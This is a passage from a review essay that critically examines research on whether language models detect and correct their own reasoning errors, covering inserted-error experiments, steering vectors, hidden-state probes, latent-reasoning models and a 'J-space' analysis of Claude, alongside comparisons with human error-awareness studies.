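Phan and colleagues infer that the model detects the error and corrects it without saying so. But the model could reach $18 more simply, without detecting the error. When it has written "3 + 4 =" in its answer, the earlier text makes 6 more likely, because models often copy what they have already written, while what the model learned about arithmetic makes 7 more likely. If the model writes 7, the rest of the solution follows from it, and the model never needs to compare the 7 with the 6 or treat the 6 as wrong. In people, a correct eye movement can likewise follow a wrong one because both were being prepared at once and the correct one was ready second.

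This explanation fits a difference between the two studies. GPT-4 was continuing the faulty solution, and it seldom recovered once a wrong result had appeared twice. The R1 models recovered from errors that had run through all of their thinking, but they were starting a new solution. The studies also used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Phan and colleagues considered both this objection and the possibility that the models had memorised the answers. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems in each of their control experiments where a right answer followed wrong thinking.

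| | Qwen3-4B | R1, 8B | R1, 14B | R1, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 20 | 55 | 77 | 74 |
| New problems | 49 | 69 | 71 | 72 |
| Question hidden | 12 | 41 | 62 | 67 |
| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 12 | 32 | 55 | 63 |
| Thinking stops right after the error | 81 | 67 | 78 | 80 |

GPT-5 created the new problems by rewriting each GSM8K problem with different names and numbers. The models recovered about as often on these as on the originals, or more often, which is good evidence that they weren't reciting answers memorised from their training data.

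The experimenters hide the question to show that the model doesn't ignore its thinking, which is then all it has. But the model can solve the problem again without the question, because the thinking restates the figures. In the example, it still includes the 16 eggs Janet has, the 3 she eats, the 4 she uses for muffins and the $2 price. To rule this out, the experimenters would have to remove the 3 and the 4 and leave only the wrong total.

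Forcing the answer to begin with "Based on my thinking above" has a similar weakness. The model in the example writes those words and then calculates 3 + 4 = 7 anyway. But the phrase lowered the rate in all four models, which suggests that how much they rely on the earlier text can vary.

Phan and colleagues regard the last row as a sign of even stronger self-correction. Solving the problem again would also produce this result, because the models have less wrong text to copy. Qwen3-4B's figure jumped from 20 to 81 per cent partly because the experimenters stopped its thinking, so it could correct the error only in its answer.

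*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more direct test, which compares a model's normal answer with the one it gives when it has to answer immediately after thinking. In the duck problem, the model would have to give the amount without any working. An answer of $20 would show that the recovery depends on the second calculation. An answer of $18 would be evidence against this, though the model might still have done the sum within its layers.

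### Other models' errors and their own

The error "3 + 4 = 6" was inserted, not made by the model itself. To study models' own errors, Phan and colleagues ran the same models on the original problems with nothing inserted. They found wrong thinking followed by a right answer in at most 1.9 per cent of runs, and write that the behaviour almost disappears.

However, these are percentages of all runs, and the thinking was wrong in only a few of them. The fairer measure is how often the answer was right when the thinking was wrong, which can be calculated from the GSM8K results.

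| | Own errors, per cent of all runs | Own errors, per cent of runs with wrong thinking | Inserted errors, per cent of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.2 | 5 | 20 |
| R1, 8B | 1.9 | 11 | 55 |
| R1, 14B | 0.5 | 7 | 77 |
| R1, 32B | 0.5 | 9 | 74 |

The middle column is based on few cases, since 0.5 per cent of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems is about seven. Even so, the models recovered from inserted errors far more often than from their own.

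An inserted error in a problem that the model can solve is like a slip, because the model has what it needs to get the right answer. Its own errors are more often like mistakes, concentrated in problems that are too hard for it. Both explanations of silent recovery therefore predict the gap. A model that cannot tell what the right step would have been has little basis for detecting the error, and a model that solves the problem again is likely to go wrong again. A set of a model's own slips, on problems that it solves on most other attempts, would separate the two explanations.

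Models can sometimes recover from their own errors when someone inserts an expression of doubt into their reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) inserted phrases such as "Hmm, I'm not sure" into failed solutions by two Qwen3 base models. The models then recovered more often, although the phrases didn't indicate where the error was. So on at least some of these problems, the models were capable of a better answer but didn't reach it unprompted. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) similarly concludes from four other models that poor monitoring is the main obstacle to self-correction. These models also had trouble with the repair itself, fixing fewer than 40 per cent of errors even when they had the error's location.

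### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues have a second argument for detection, from the models' hidden states. For 1,000 GSM8K problems, they compared two runs that both ended in the right answer. In one the thinking was right, and in the other it contained an inserted error. They averaged the hidden states *h* over all the tokens of each final answer and subtracted:

*v* = average *h* after altered thinking − average *h* after unaltered thinking

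They call *v* the *critique vector*. When they translated it into scores for each token in the vocabulary, the highest scores went to words such as "Wait", "however" and "but actually" in the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, and "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B. Unlike this vector, the base model's backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found did not similarly boost "wait".

Steering along *v* changed how often the models recovered. Qwen3-4B gave the right answer after 77 per cent of inserted errors without steering, almost 90 per cent with *v* added, and slightly over 50 per cent with *v* subtracted. The models also got better at finding the first wrong step in solutions written by others. On ProcessBench, which tests this, they located about 5 percentage points more of the errors, and their overall accuracy rose by about 2 points. As a control, Phan and colleagues steered with the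 model's representation of the word "wrong", which had small effects in no consistent direction.

These results show that *v* influences recovery, but not that it represents the detection of an error. It could instead make a model rely less on the text in front of it. After an inserted error, such a model would copy the 6 less often and solve the problem again more often. It would also disagree more readily when judging someone else's solution. In signal detection theory, this would be a lower criterion for calling something an error, which can raise accuracy if the original criterion was too high. Consistent with this, Qwen3-4B sometimes rejected more correct solutions under positive steering.

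If *v* improved error detection in general, it should also help with ordinary problems. The gains there were modest, and accuracy fell slightly in two of the sixteen comparisons. The largest gain on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's rise from 57.7 to 62.9 per cent, is difficult to interpret because the same model had solved 96 per cent of GSM8K problems without steering in the experiment on its own errors.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) obtained a different result in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a direction that separates right from wrong solutions. Steering against it raised accuracy by at most 4 points in two Qwen2.5 models. Steering with the two directions need not have the same effect, because the critique vector was computed from two sets of runs that both end in right answers and differ in whether the answer contradicts the thinking.

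### What the probe might be reading

Phan and colleagues also trained a probe to tell the two sets of runs apart, and it did so almost perfectly. But only one set contains GPT-5's faulty text, and later hidden states depend on earlier text, so the probe may have learned only to detect altered thinking.

In reply, Phan and colleagues applied the probe to altered runs in which the model did not recover. They argue that a probe that recognised only alteration should class these runs as recovered too. The probe classed 64 to 68 per cent of them as recovered, compared with about 99 per cent of the runs that did recover. They describe the lower figures as close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

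The figure for unrecovered runs should be compared with the figure for unaltered runs, not with 50 per cent. The probe hardly ever puts unaltered runs in the recovered class, so if it ignored alteration and responded only to recovery, it should have put few unrecovered runs there either. It put about two thirds of them there. Alteration evidently has a large effect on the probe, but recovery matters too, since the figure was 68 per cent for unrecovered runs and 99 per cent for recovered ones. With the question hidden, the figure for unrecovered runs fell to 46 and 34 per cent in the two larger R1 models but stayed at about two thirds in the other two models.

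Their other reply is stronger. They trained a new probe only on altered runs, to separate those that recovered from those that did not. Given one run of each kind from new GSM8K problems, the probe ranked them correctly 89 to 99 per cent of the time. It can't rely on the presence of an inserted error, because every run has one.

The probe can still rely on the answer, because the hidden states are averaged over all the tokens of the final answer. In a recovered run, those tokens include "3 + 4 = 7" and "$18", which contradict the thinking, and in an unrecovered run they typically repeat the wrong result. A probe that detects whether the answer agrees with the thinking would do well, but it would be detecting the outcome of the recovery instead of its cause. The "but actually" in the critique vector could have the same origin. Hidden states from the end of the thinking, before the answer begins,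 would avoid this problem, and they would be better evidence of an error signal if they predicted which runs would recover.

### Changing answers without words

Some experimental models do much of their reasoning without writing anything. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Its developers varied the number of passes during training, so researchers can stop it after any pass and see the answer it would give.

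Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, tracked which option Huginn favoured over 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions with four options. On a question about what starfish are, given that they aren't fish, Huginn first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row, and another then led for at least three and became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32 per cent of cases. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question.

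Cui and Ye describe this as the ability "to be wrong, notice, and recover", but only 52 per cent of the reversals ended at the right answer. The abandoned options they report are all wrong answers, and their shares add up to 100 per cent. Either Huginn never gave up a right answer for a wrong one, or Cui and Ye left such cases out. If they left them out, the 72 per cent should be compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance among three wrong answers, not the 25 per cent they use, though it would still be a clear preference.

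Cases with a reversal had 34 per cent higher accuracy than cases without one, but the two groups contained different questions, and nobody prevented a reversal to see whether accuracy would fall. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) shows that such interventions are possible. In another type of model that reasons without words, replacing the hidden state at one step with the state from a different problem could redirect the final answer.

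The preference for similar options suggests that Huginn matches words quickly and retrieves facts more slowly. If so, "fish" leads until the slower information arrives, like the early votes in Rabbitt's committee, and Huginn doesn't need to detect an error to switch answers. Huginn never gives "fish" as its answer, so the reversal is closer to a change of mind before a response than to a correction after one. Researchers dispute whether Huginn reasons step by step at all. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence that it does, and more passes improved its results on GSM8K only marginally.

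Training can teach a model to correct its hidden states. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a model whose developers randomly corrupted some of its stored intermediate values during training. They write that, to do well, the model must learn to detect a wrong value and correct it before proceeding. But it could also do well by recalculating every value on each pass, whether or not it was wrong.

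## Error signals inside a model and what it says about its answer

A system that answers a question and then judges its answer wrong needs some information that did not decide the answer. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked out when a system has such information. They compared three models of how people form confidence in a decision, which differ in how closely the evidence behind the confidence is tied to the evidence behind the decision.

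### One signal or two

Suppose a person sees dots drifting left or right, with both equally likely, and has to say which. Her evidence *x* is a noisy reading that averages +1 when the dots move right and −1 when they move left, with a standard deviation of 1. She answers "right" whenever *x* is positive. The probability that the dots really moved right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*x*))

If *x* is 0.3, she answers "right", and if *x* is −0.3, she answers "left", both with a confidence of 0.65. In this *first-order* model, she always chooses the answer that the evidence makes more likely, so her confidence never falls below 0.5. This means she can be unsure of her answer but can't conclude that it was wrong.

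Suppose the dots moved left, *x* was 0.3 by chance, and she receives a second reading of −1.5 with independent noise. In the *postdecisional* model, she adds this reading to the first, as if she were still deciding. In the *second-order* model, the process that sets her confidence has no access to *x*. It combines the second reading with her answer, "right", and the fact that 84 per cent of her answers are correct. The second reading makes "left" 20 times as likely as "right". Given her accuracy, her answer makes "right" about 5 times as likely as "left". Combining the two makes "left" nearly 4 times as likely as "right".

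| Model | Evidence behind her confidence | Confidence in "right" |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Postdecisional | 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2 | 0.08 |
| Second-order | −1.5, and the fact that she answered "right" | 0.21 |

The postdecisional and second-order models both detect the error, so showing that a system detects its errors counts against the first-order model but doesn't establish the second-order one. The postdecisional model is close to Rabbitt's committee, in which late votes overturn an early decision. Only the second-order model predicts that a person's own response informs her confidence, so researchers can test this prediction to tell it apart from the postdecisional model. In two experiments, *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* found that people were better at judging their decisions when they had information about their own response.

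In a language model, the probabilities of the answer's tokens correspond to *x*. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model relying on these probabilities alone could not detect an error, because it chose the answer for being the most probable. That holds when there are two possible answers. With an open question, a model might give its best answer a probability of 0.2 and spread the rest over dozens of others. It could then infer from the same probabilities that its answer is probably wrong, although it would have no better one to offer. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether models use a second signal.

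### Asking a model to check its answers

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the open model Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma first gave a short answer without any reasoning and chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a second prompt, the researchers showed Gemma the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. In a third, they added this verdict and asked Gemma for the correct answer.

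Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5 per cent on its first answers to 79.2 per cent on its last. It marked 98 per cent of its right answers as correct, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (*d*′) of 1.67. The students in Shalgi and Deouell's betting experiment reported errors they hadn't made about as rarely as Gemma did, but they reported half of their real errors, while Gemma flagged fewer than a third.

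Gemma rejected wrong answers more often when it had not produced them. On a subset of the questions, it endorsed 59 per cent of its own wrong answers, 31 per cent of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, and 2 per cent of absurd ones. As with the arithmetic errors that Phan and colleagues inserted, this may be because Gemma could usually answer these questions correctly.

### Predicting the verdict

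Kumaran and colleagues trained probes to predict Gemma's later responses from its hidden state at a single token, the line break that follows the answer in the second prompt. This token comes before the request to check the answer, so its hidden state can reflect the question and the answer but not the request.

They measured the probes' success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a probe that separates flagged errors from endorsed ones, this is the chance that it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair with one error of each kind, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each row of the table is a separate analysis.

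| What is predicted | Answers included | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Measures combined | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | All | 0.665 | 0.800 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict | 1,764 wrong | 0.530 | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the answer changes | 1,764 wrong | 0.508 | 0.657 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the new answer is right | 856 wrong and changed | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

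The combined measures in the first row include whether the answer was right, and those in the last two rows include how much more likely Gemma was to give "yes" than "no" as its verdict.

Token probabilities barely predict which wrong answers Gemma will flag. Stated confidence predicts this better, and the hidden state much better still. Kumaran and colleagues also report a lower figure of 0.892 for wrong answers, apparently from a probe trained on right and wrong answers together, but even this is well above the figure for stated confidence. The words of the question and answer can't explain these results, because a classifier that used only the words and the word count did little better than chance.

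The last row is the basis for the claim that Gemma's hidden states reveal which errors it can fix. An AUROC of 0.614 is weak, but the other measures do no better than chance. The probe did better (0.862) on a different task, judging how two sentences relate.

Steyvers and Peters suggest that language models may not form second-order evaluations of their answers unless prompted to. The results at the line break count against this, because the prompt had not yet asked for a check. But they don't show whether the evaluation is second-order or postdecisional, meaning that Gemma simply continues to process the question. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found conflicting results on the broader issue and no shared definition of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

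### Restoring and removing a hidden state

To test whether Gemma uses the information at the line break, Kumaran and colleagues ran 1,000 questions through the second prompt but replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. Gemma then had no information about which answer it was checking, and its *d*′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. When they put back the original hidden state at the line break, at layer 30 of 62, *d*′ rose to 0.89, recovering about 74 per cent of the loss.

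Kumaran and colleagues removed the same hidden state from an otherwise normal run by replacing it with an average, which changed *d*′ by at most 0.06 at any layer. The effect was probably small because later tokens can get the same information from the answer's last token. At layer 27, removing the state at the answer's last token lowered *d*′ to 0.82, and removing both states lowered it to 0.31. The state at the line break is thus enough to restore most of Gemma's error detection, but Gemma can also detect errors without it.

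The experiment does not show which part of the restored state matters. That state may contain an evaluation of the answer, as Kumaran and colleagues believe. It may also contain the answer itself, copied from earlier tokens, and later layers could then evaluate it. Restoring only the component the probe reads would help distinguish these possibilities.

Probes could also predict the verdict from the hidden states at later tokens in the prompt, but restoring those states did not bring back any error detection. A model therefore does not always use the information that a probe can decode from its hidden states.

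### The errors that a model endorses

Predicting which errors Gemma will flag does not show that any internal signal distinguishes the errors it endorses from right answers. Suppose a signal is 2 after every flagged error and 0 after every other answer. A probe that read this signal would predict perfectly which errors Gemma flags, but the signal would be the same after endorsed errors as after right answers. Such a signal would resemble the Pe, which is larger after errors that people report than after errors they don't.

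In a model, the equivalent of an ERN after an unreported error would be a signal that separates wrong answers from right ones *among the answers the model endorses*. Kumaran and colleagues did not train a probe to do this. Their main probe's output correlates strongly with how much Gemma prefers "yes" to "no" (*r* = 0.91), and less strongly with whether the answer was right (*r* = 0.46).

They do report that, on the trivia questions, Gemma's stated confidence was lower on average for the wrong answers it endorsed than for the right ones. Some of its doubt about these errors therefore appeared in its stated confidence, as it does when a student calls a response correct but bets only one credit on it. To count as hidden, an error signal would have to distinguish right from wrong among answers that the model both endorses and states with high confidence. On the sentence task, Gemma's stated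 confidence was slightly higher for the wrong answers it endorsed (0.61) than for the right ones (0.57).

A signal that separates wrong answers from right ones could also reflect how hard the questions are. When Kumaran and colleagues erased the answer from the prompt of their second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, its *d*′ fell only from 1.44 to 0.83. Qwen could still partly distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones without having the answers, probably because the questions themselves indicated their difficulty.

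Kumaran and colleagues estimated difficulty for Gemma by asking it each question 20 times and counting the right answers. The stronger evidence that the error signal is independent of difficulty is that the hidden state still improved predictions of whether Gemma would change its answer after they took this count into account. They also take as evidence that the probe for the verdict and a probe for the count had almost perpendicular weights, but two directions picked at random in a space of more than 5,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular too.

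### Changing an answer after endorsing it

In the cases where Gemma had endorsed a wrong answer, it gave a different answer to the third prompt 27 per cent of the time (about 330 of some 1,220 cases). About a third of the new answers were right. These cases resemble the typists' unreported corrections, although here the denial of the error comes before the correction.

The 27 per cent has to be compared with how often the model changes *right* answers it has endorsed. Kumaran and colleagues write that Gemma hardly ever changed these, and give exact figures for Qwen.

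| | Endorsed right answers changed | Endorsed wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trivia | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, sentence task | 0.1% | 0.2% |

On trivia questions, wrong answers are clearly less stable than right ones, even after the model has endorsed them. This could be because the model has detected some of the errors, or because it has so little information about the questions it gets wrong that any change in the prompt may change its answer. Most of the new answers were also wrong, which fits the second explanation.

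The prompts may also have contributed. The first prompt forbade reasoning, but the third did not, and the responses to it often included some. The model may therefore have worked out the answer again, just as the R1 models may have solved the duck problem a second time. On the sentence task, the third prompt allowed only a one-word answer, and Gemma almost never changed an answer it had endorsed. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. A direct test would use the third prompt without showing the model its first answer or its verdict. If the model's new answer differed from its first just as often, the changes would not depend on checking the first answer.

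Kumaran and colleagues predicted which of the endorsed errors Gemma would change. Their AUROC was 0.867 using the hidden state at the line break and 0.556 using Gemma's outputs. The hidden state therefore contains information about these errors that isn't in the verdict. But this analysis only compares endorsed errors with each other, and a hidden state that reflected how well Gemma knew the topic could produce the same result.

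### Probes for right and wrong answers

Other researchers have trained probes to detect correctness. According to Kumaran and colleagues' review, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) separated true from false statements with 60 to 80 per cent accuracy. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed the answer tokens, where the signal was concentrated. They also found that a model can encode the right answer while consistently giving a wrong one. Zhang and others (2025), cited in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), predicted whether reasoning models' intermediate answers were correct. These findings show that a model's hidden states can contain more information about correctness than its text does, but finding a signal for endorsed errors requires a narrower comparison.

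Yuan and colleagues trained a probe to classify Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to maths problems as right or wrong, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. In 65 per cent of the wrong solutions, the stated confidence was at least 4 although the probe classed the solution as wrong. They conclude that models detect errors internally while expressing confidence in their wrong answers. However, they don't report how many right solutions the probe also classed as wrong.

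The difficulty of the problems may explain much of their result. After the first step of a solution, the probe could already predict whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.79. If the model had not yet made the error, the probe can't have been detecting a reaction to it. The same objection applies to the wave that Yin and colleagues recorded a second before a wrong response to a Chinese character.

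To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In three of four models, the probe gave wrong solutions clearly higher error scores on average, but only 13 to 24 problems per model had solutions of both kinds. In a fifth model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrong solutions scored slightly lower across 14 problems, but the difference was not significant.

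A practical test also suggests that the probe is poor at telling right from wrong solutions to the same problem. Qwen2.5-3B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and at least one was right for 88 per cent of the problems. Choosing the solution that the probe rated least likely to be wrong gave the right answer 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a random choice and 75 per cent for the most common answer.

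*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models with repeated layers, such as Huginn. Early in the reasoning, hidden states did little to help predict which questions a model would answer correctly once question difficulty was taken into account. But they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

There is thus some evidence, though not much, that hidden states differ between wrong answers and right answers to equally difficult questions. Neither study limits this comparison to answers that the model confidently endorsed. Researchers could do so by having a model answer the same questions many times, keeping only the answers it confidently endorsed, and comparing the hidden states for right and wrong answers to each question.

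### Having the right answer without using it

An error signal must be able to influence what the model does next, but some information that can be decoded from a model has little visible influence on its output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe could often read the right value from a model's last layer when the model had just given a wrong one. In one condition the probe was right 74 per cent of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

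Yuan and colleagues argue that the error signal in their models has no influence. When they blended in hidden states from correct solutions, the smaller model's output became incoherent and its accuracy fell from 65 per cent to zero. But mixing states from two different texts may disrupt a model whether or not the model uses an error signal. Subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent. All of the larger model's percentages in this experiment are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that there were only 15 problems and that the improvement amounts to two more correct answers.

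*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer case of information that a model has but does not use. Four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, were given short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and asked whether they were valid. When only one of the two numbers was wrong, as here, the models judged between about 60 and 99 per cent of the examples correctly. They struggled when both numbers were wrong in the same way, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12 per cent of these correctly. Yet all four models always got the sum right when asked to complete it themselves.

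The models seem to check whether the two numbers match instead of whether the sum is right. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to *consistency heads*, components in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the two numbers. They recorded the activity of six of these heads on an example where the numbers differed, and inserted it while the model read an example where both were 16. This made the model detect many more of the errors.

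A probe could read the correct sum, 13, only from the higher layers, which is too late for a comparison in the middle layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore added the hidden state from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where the sum is available, at layer 1 of the next token. This improved the model's accuracy on matching errors by around 81 per cent.

Under the mismatch account of the ERN, these models have both the written result and the correct one but don't compare them. A probe that finds the correct sum in a hidden state has therefore not found an error signal. Writing the sum out could have a similar effect to Bertolazzi and colleagues' intervention, because the new tokens enter the model at its lowest layer. However, the experimenters wrote all the errors themselves, and the results may not extend to larger models or harder problems.

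### From a requested check to backtracking

Kumaran and colleagues found this signal in Gemma and suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use it to trigger backtracking whenever they commit to an intermediate result. The researchers did not test this hypothesis. The models they studied answered without a chain of thought and checked their answers because they were prompted to, whereas a reasoning model writes "Wait" without being told when to.

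The hypothesis would fit Ward and colleagues' finding that a base model already represents a state that leads to backtracking after distillation. But it is unclear whether that state reflects errors, and Kumaran and colleagues did not check whether it is related to their signal.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by measuring the signal after each step of a chain of thought. They could check whether it is stronger after wrong steps than after equally difficult right ones, and whether strengthening it makes the model backtrack. If the signal were also stronger after wrong steps that the model doesn't comment on, it would be much closer to an ERN after an unreported error than anything measured in Gemma.

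## What could count as error awareness in a model

Suppose researchers found a signal that follows a reasoning model's own wrong steps and makes it backtrack. Whether the model would then be aware of its errors depends on the criterion for awareness, and there are at least four candidates.

The simplest criterion for error awareness in a model is that the model's text identifies the error. This criterion comes from experiments on people, in which researchers treat a participant's report of an error as the sign of awareness.

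A second criterion comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information is conscious when many different processes, such as speech, reasoning and planning, can use it at the same time. An error signal would meet this criterion if the model could use it to answer questions or change its plans, as well as to trigger a correction.

According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. To be aware of an error in this sense, a model would have to represent itself as having taken something false to be true.

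The last criterion is phenomenal consciousness, which requires that there is something it is like for the model to notice the error.

### One wrong sum, three cases

Suppose a model has to work out how many seats are in a hall with 17 rows of 24 seats and 50 more on a balcony. The answer is 458. In each of these invented cases, the model first writes that 17 × 24 = 398 but still ends with 458.

In the first case, the model continues "Wait, that is wrong, it is 408". Just before this, its hidden states contain an error signal that is absent after correct results. The signal causes the announcement and would also lower the model's stated confidence in 398 or make the model recheck its other sums. The model also represents that it had itself taken 398 to be correct.

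In the second case, the model writes 398 and then, without comment, 408 + 50 = 458. The same signal is present and could have all the same effects, but it represents only that the product 398 is wrong, and nothing in the model represents having believed that 398 was right.

The third case has exactly the same text as the first, but no error signal. The model habitually writes "Wait, that is wrong" after multiplications, and would have written it after 408 too. It gets the right product only because it recalculates.

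| Criterion | Announced, with a signal | Silent | Announced, no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text states the error | Yes | No | Yes |
| The signal is widely available | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model represents itself as mistaken | Yes | No | No |
| There is something it is like | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Someone who reads only the text can't tell the first case from the third, and would count only the second as unaware. The workspace criterion groups the first case with the second, and under the higher-order criterion only the first counts as aware.

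These verdicts would change if the hidden states were slightly different, even if the text stayed the same. If the signal in the first case could only trigger "Wait", it would fail the workspace criterion. If the model in the second case had no signal and just multiplied again, as the R1 models may have done in the duck problem, it would fail the first three criteria.

The conclusions about the third case hold only up to the announcement, because the model could then come to represent the error by reading its own words.

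### Silence is not denial

The typists who pressed backspace and then denied making an error had been asked about it, but nobody asks the model in the second case. The model is more like a typist who presses backspace and keeps typing, so an observer can't tell what she could report. A model may also not mention an error because the prompt asked for a short solution, or because its training rewarded only the final answer.

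To show that a model lacks access to an error signal, researchers would have to ask it about the error and find that the signal doesn't affect its answer. They would also have to check that the model doesn't use the signal in other ways, such as to set its confidence or choose what to recheck.

### Reading what a model could say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for information that is available to a model whether or not the model mentions it. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

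Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how strongly a hidden state disposes the model to say each word in its vocabulary, now or later. A small change to the hidden state *h* at one layer and token changes the last layer's states at that token and at later ones. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*

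Apart from a rescaling step, the scores for all the words are then *W* · *J* · *h*, where *W* is the matrix that Ward and colleagues used to turn their backtracking direction into word scores. They used *W* without *J*, which assumes that earlier layers encode words the way the last layer does. Multiplying by *J* first corrects for the difference between the layers.

The average matters because a state can raise a word's score for reasons specific to one text. For example, a state that represents a spider may raise the score of "eight" when the question is about legs. Across many texts, such effects should largely cancel out, leaving a general tendency to output "spider".

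The lens assigns each word a direction, and only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a time. The *J-space* is the set of states that combinations of so few directions can produce. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in hidden states, and it has meaningful content mainly in layers about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model.

### Report, control and silent reasoning

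To test whether Claude could report what it was thinking of, Gurnee and colleagues asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before Claude answered. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, Claude named rugby.

They also split the representations of many concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of a typical representation, but swapping it put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the outside part at the same strength.

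In a test of deliberate control, Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". When told to ignore a concept, Claude only partly kept it out of the J-space.

The test of silent reasoning used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such replacements produced the expected answer in 70 per cent of 50 similar prompts. The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so its link with report is partly built in. The link with reasoning is more informative because it is not built in.

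A workspace should also make one representation available for many purposes. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The success rate ranged from 42 of 48 exchanges for countries to none of 48 for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens may not find the right directions for them. Either would make arithmetic errors hard to study with this method, although the lens did show the intermediate results of some sums.

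Much of what Claude does bypasses the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space as Claude processed a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish. It also still noticed a French sentence inserted into the passage. So Claude can detect that something is out of place without using the J-space's label for the language. But the detection itself may have entered the J-space, since Claude reported it. The experiment also used only eight passages.

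Writing the steps down also makes a model less dependent on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude's performance on GSM8K dropped much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. A reasoning model may therefore keep track of an error partly in its text and partly in its hidden states.

### Does the J-space register Claude's own errors?

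The main text of the paper reports no experiment on errors that Claude made in its own reasoning, but several experiments come close. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the J-space contains "ERROR" when Claude reads code that it didn't write and that has a bug nobody has pointed out.

Gurnee and colleagues also wrote the beginnings of some of Claude's answers, including false statements such as a wrong capital city. Words such as "false" and "although" were then common in the J-space, and Claude rarely went on to defend the statement. The base model's J-space contained such words too. Although these errors appeared in Claude's own answers, the experimenters had put them there, as Phan and colleagues did with arithmetic errors.

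In other trials, the inserted beginning committed Claude to an option that it had previously rejected, for example on whether to put animal welfare or low food prices first. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, much more so than after factual errors. Claude still argued for the option in 88 per cent of these trials. These results are good evidence that a model can have an internal objection that its text doesn't express, although disliking an option is different from detecting an error.

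In the closest experiment, Claude had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept nearly always appeared in the J-space anyway, and words suggesting failure often appeared too.

| Share of trials in which the word appeared | Base model | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 17% | 93% |
| "damn" | 30% | 82% |

Neither kind of word appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, but acknowledge the words may be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Because Claude failed nearly every time, they could not compare failures with successes. If "damn" appeared just as often when Claude kept the concept out, it would not be an error signal.

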